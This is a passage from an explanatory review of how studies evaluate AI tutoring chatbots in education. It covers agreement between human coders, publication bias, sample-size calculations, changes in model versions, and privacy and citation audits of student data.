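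Human graders also vary. Two people who had refined StudyChat's coding rules together reached a kappa of 0.91 on the broad kinds of message. When four people coded new messages without discussion, their agreement averaged 0.58, about the same as GPT-4.1's agreement with them. Reporting only the 0.91 would make the coding scheme look much more reliable.

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems or dialogues that developers can run on any model, which makes scores easier to compare. Existing tutoring benchmarks mostly use controlled settings and often focus on mathematics, according to *EduWild*. They rate things like how a tutor responds to a pupil's mistake, but not whether the pupil could check the reply. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a synthesis of research up to August 2026, concludes that LLM tutors can improve learning, but that high scores for teaching quality are not enough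 to show that they do.

Some developers test tutors on simulated students, which are language models that play the part of a learner. This doesn't fully avoid the privacy problem, because the best simulators learn from real students' work. In *INSIDE the Student's Mind*, Niousha, Kang and Norouzi (2026) trained models on 6,911 homework submissions from 445 programming students at the University of California, Berkeley. These models imitated students' code far better than GPT-5 did from a prompt alone, but at most 57.9% of the intentions in a simulated student's reasoning matched what the real student changed next. Simulated students also have no private information of their own to disclose and no reason to worry about who reads the log.

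### What reviews of evaluation practice report

Most published evaluations are based on people's opinions. Al-Shamaileh, Mubin and Nizamuddin (2025), in *Talking Tech in Education*, reviewed 124 empirical studies from 2014 to 2024 and grouped what the studies assessed into eight themes, including technology acceptance, learning outcomes and usability. Surveys were the most common method, followed by interviews.

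In *Chatbots in education*, Debets, Banihashem and colleagues (2025) reviewed 71 papers located in October 2023 and found much the same. The studies mainly evaluated chatbots through users' perceptions and usually judged them effective. The reviewers also warn of publication bias, in which favourable results are published more often than unfavourable ones, and of a focus on short-term effects.

Neither review's abstract says how many studies measured trust, privacy or transparency. Trust may be part of technology acceptance, but neither abstract lists privacy or transparency among the things the studies assessed. *Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)*, the course tutor paper mentioned earlier, evaluated trust along with usability and learning. It also notes that most published evaluations of such tutors rely on simulation, expert annotation or automated scores instead of real learners.

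By the end of June 2026, the Stanford review's repository held 1,686 papers on AI in education, of which 52 (3%) met the reviewers' standard for evidence of cause and effect. But many of the others were descriptive studies or reviews that were not designed to test causes. A fairer figure comes from the 868 papers added for the November 2026 update. Of these, 201 were randomised trials or quasi-experiments (which compare groups without random assignment), and 32 of the 201 (16%) met the standard. Gemini 3.0 Flash screened most of the papers before any person read them, and Walker and colleagues warn that it may have rejected some sound studies.

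Their tables summarise the findings of all 52 studies, some of which tested other tools, such as automated feedback for teachers. Trust or credibility appears in two summaries:

- Forty-two American undergraduates used AI under different rules. Those who had to answer a question before consulting it found it less credible than those with free access.
- In a study of 197 college students, those who received feedback from GPT-5 trusted it about as much as others trusted feedback from a human educator.

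Another study is relevant to disclosure because it gave 148 adults the same kind of AI feedback, labelled as coming from either a machine or a person. None of the short summaries of the 52 studies mentions privacy or whether students could trace an answer to its source. Some of the studies may still have measured these things, but that was evidently not the purpose of most of them.

### Why small trials mislead

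Among the 28 new studies of student-facing tools in the Stanford review, 19 had fewer than 350 participants and four had 42 or fewer. How many participants a study needs depends on the size of the effect it is trying to detect. Researchers usually express effects in standard deviations, which lets them compare tests with different marking scales. If exam marks have a standard deviation of 15 points, an effect of 0.3 standard deviations is 4.5 points.

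For two groups of equal size, the number of students needed in each is approximately

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

where *d* is the effect. The 1.96 belongs to a two-sided test at the 5% level, which gives a false alarm one time in 20 if the chatbot has no effect. The 0.84 belongs to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is real. For an effect of 0.3, the formula gives

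*n* = 15.7 / 0.09 ≈ 175 students per group

With only 30 students per group, the smallest effect that the trial can reliably detect is

*d* = √(15.7 / 30) ≈ 0.72

That is almost 11 points on the exam. Many universities would be pleased with a tutor that raised marks by 4.5 points, or 0.3 standard deviations, but a trial with 30 students per group would fail to detect that improvement about four times out of five. A difference has to reach about 0.5 standard deviations to be statistically significant in such a trial, so every significant result would overstate the true gain by at least two thirds.

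A trial needs more students when whole classes use a chatbot together, because classmates share a teacher and tend to get similar results. With classes of 25 and a correlation of 0.1 between classmates' marks, it needs 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4 times as many, or almost 600 students (24 classes) per group. Adjusting for students' earlier marks can reduce this number.

Meta-analyses that pool small trials can overstate benefits when unsuccessful trials go unpublished. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* re-examined 1,840 effect sizes from 67 meta-analyses and found strong evidence of severe publication bias, along with extreme differences between studies. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit by Patrick O'Neill, who teaches at a community college in Indiana. He examined 14 of 39 meta-analyses on AI in education, all 39 of which reported benefits, and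 found serious flaws in the sample. A journal has retracted one of the meta-analyses after a complaint from two Norwegian scholars. O'Neill also found that two thirds of calls for papers on the subject specifically invited work on AI's benefits.

### Poor comparisons, short trials and changing models

Some of the studies behind those meta-analyses had no fair comparison group. In one, nursing students who studied for three hours a week with an instructor and AI did better than students who had no study sessions, so the effect of the AI can't be separated from that of the instructor or the extra study time. In 2025, *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* criticized studies of AI tutors for always comparing them with no tutor and never with a human one. At least one trial in the Stanford review has since partly filled that gap. It assigned 165 British pupils either to human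 tutors or to Google's LearnLM model with a human checking its messages, and the pupils with LearnLM did at least as well.

Short experiments can also miss what happens on a real course. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, discusses a randomised trial with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at an American public university. Among sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and activity on the course website by 0.90 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that the tutor displaced other ways of studying. A 20-minute laboratory task could not detect this, because participants have no other coursework during the task.

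Students may put more effort into using a tool for a few weeks simply because it is new. In a short trial, this novelty effect looks like a benefit of the chatbot. Researchers can look for it in a longer trial by reporting use and results week by week. Several studies in the Stanford review lasted a single session of 25 minutes or less, and Walker and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not yet show long-term learning gains.

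Studies are also hard to compare when they name only "ChatGPT" as the chatbot they tested, because that name has covered many models since 2022. *A Meta-Analysis of LLM Effects on Students across Qualification, Socialisation, and Subjectification* (2025) found that a single model dominated the research and that 81% of it took place in higher education. The results may not carry over to other models or other kinds of students.

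A named model can change during a study because a vendor can replace it mid-term without changing the product's name. *EduWild* records the model each chatbot was set to use when the team exported the data, and nearly all the chatbots using OpenAI models were set to GPT-5.4. The conversations go back to February 2025, before GPT-5.4 existed, so some of the recorded failures came from older models that the dataset does not identify.

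Publication adds more delay. The English trial with GPT-3.5 appeared in 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT launched with that model. Its finding that pupils overrate the help they get may well still hold, but its evidence on chatbot accuracy is out of date.

Researchers can reduce the problem by reporting the exact model version, the dates of use, the standing instructions and any documents the chatbot could search. The StudyChat paper reports most of these details. Running an open model on a university's own computer, as with the Danish audit chatbot, also helps. The model stays the same until somebody changes it, so another team could repeat the study with the same program.

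### Checking results without exposing students

Other researchers can check a study best when they have its logs, but those logs contain students' private messages. Before releasing StudyChat, McNichols and colleagues read 12 conversations from each course topic to see what personal details appeared. The main source was pasted error messages, which can include the name of a student's computer folder or an account on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The team wrote a script that deleted 6,413 possible exposures by removing patterns like these and anything that matched the class list. They then read another 12 conversations per topic and found no more personal details.

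The researchers acknowledge that some personal details may remain in the public file, which cannot be recalled once others have downloaded it. A short calculation supports their caution. If the topics correspond to the seven assignments, the second check covered 84 conversations. Finding no personal details in 84 randomly chosen conversations is still compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with details remaining in up to 3.5% of all 2,214 conversations, or nearly 80.

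*Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, the source of the earlier figures on students ignoring guidance, analyzed five sets of conversations, of which only StudyChat is public. Ethics and privacy requirements prevent the release of the other four, so outsiders can't recheck most of the analysis.

Collecting less information in the first place protects students more reliably. Students in *EduWild* opened the chatbots through anonymous links, without an account, so the researchers can't connect a conversation to a student's marks, first language or earlier visits. They call for later evaluations to cover students with different language backgrounds and accessibility needs, which would require information they deliberately did not collect. One of the AI literacy experiments described earlier has the same limitation because it kept neither transcripts nor demographic data.

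In the trial that Bartanen discusses, the estimated losses were greater among first-generation students, meaning those whose parents did not complete a degree. The researchers could see this only because they had such information about the students and the trial was large. Detecting a difference of 0.3 between a chatbot's effects on two equal halves of a class takes about 700 students per group, four times as many as detecting an overall effect of 0.3, and more if one kind of student is rare.

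A partial solution is to share different materials with different people. The *EduWild* team plans to publish its coding rules, prompts and analysis code, but to give the conversations only to researchers who agree not to re-identify anyone. A university could go further and keep the logs on its own server, run other teams' analyses there and return only totals. This would let others recheck a published percentage, but it would not suit every question, since researchers often need to read conversations to find out what is going wrong.

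### Measuring transparency and privacy directly

Universities can measure transparency with a citation audit rather than infer it from satisfaction scores. Staff take a random sample of real questions, split each answer into claims and check each claim against its cited source, which gives the precision and recall described earlier. If 80% of a chatbot's citations are sound, a sample of 100 citations will usually give a figure within about eight points of that, and a sample of 400 within about four. The real margin is somewhat wider because bad citations tend to cluster in the same answers. Researchers have audited general search chatbots and deep research modes this way, but the course chatbots described earlier have mostly had looser tests.

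A data-flow audit follows a message after it leaves the student's screen. A tester creates a fictional student with an unusual name, a set of grades and a recorded disability, then sends the chatbot a fixed list of messages, starting with "Hello". The tester searches the prompts and every company's logs for those invented details. This yields figures that a university can compare across products:

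- the share of prompts containing personal details that the question did not need
- the number of companies that received them
- the number of days until the last copy disappeared

Auditing where a chatbot sends student data requires the vendor's cooperation, because a student's browser shows only the first step. The nearest real example is The 74's examination of the Los Angeles chatbot's source code, which came only after the company had collapsed. A university could require such an audit in the contract and repeat it whenever the vendor changes its model provider.

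Evaluators can also read the instructions behind a chatbot. *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (2026) does this for 214 chatbots that 87 educators built on Playlab, coding the instructions for features including awareness of hallucination and confidentiality. Human coders agreed reasonably well across the full set of codes (kappa 0.77), so the method seems practical. However, it only shows what a teacher thought about. A chatbot whose instructions mention confidentiality may still run on a platform that keeps every message.

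A comprehension test would show whether students understand a privacy notice. After reading it, they would answer factual questions, such as whether their lecturer can read the conversation, which company runs the model and when the log will be deleted. Two randomly chosen groups could read different versions of the notice. Detecting a rise from 50% to 65% correct on one question would take about 170 students per group, which a large first-year course could supply.

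The privacy-panel study by Hadi Nezhad and colleagues came closest to testing comprehension, but its questions were about strategies and worries and had no fixed right answers. A real test could also include teaching staff, since students are likely to ask them the same questions.
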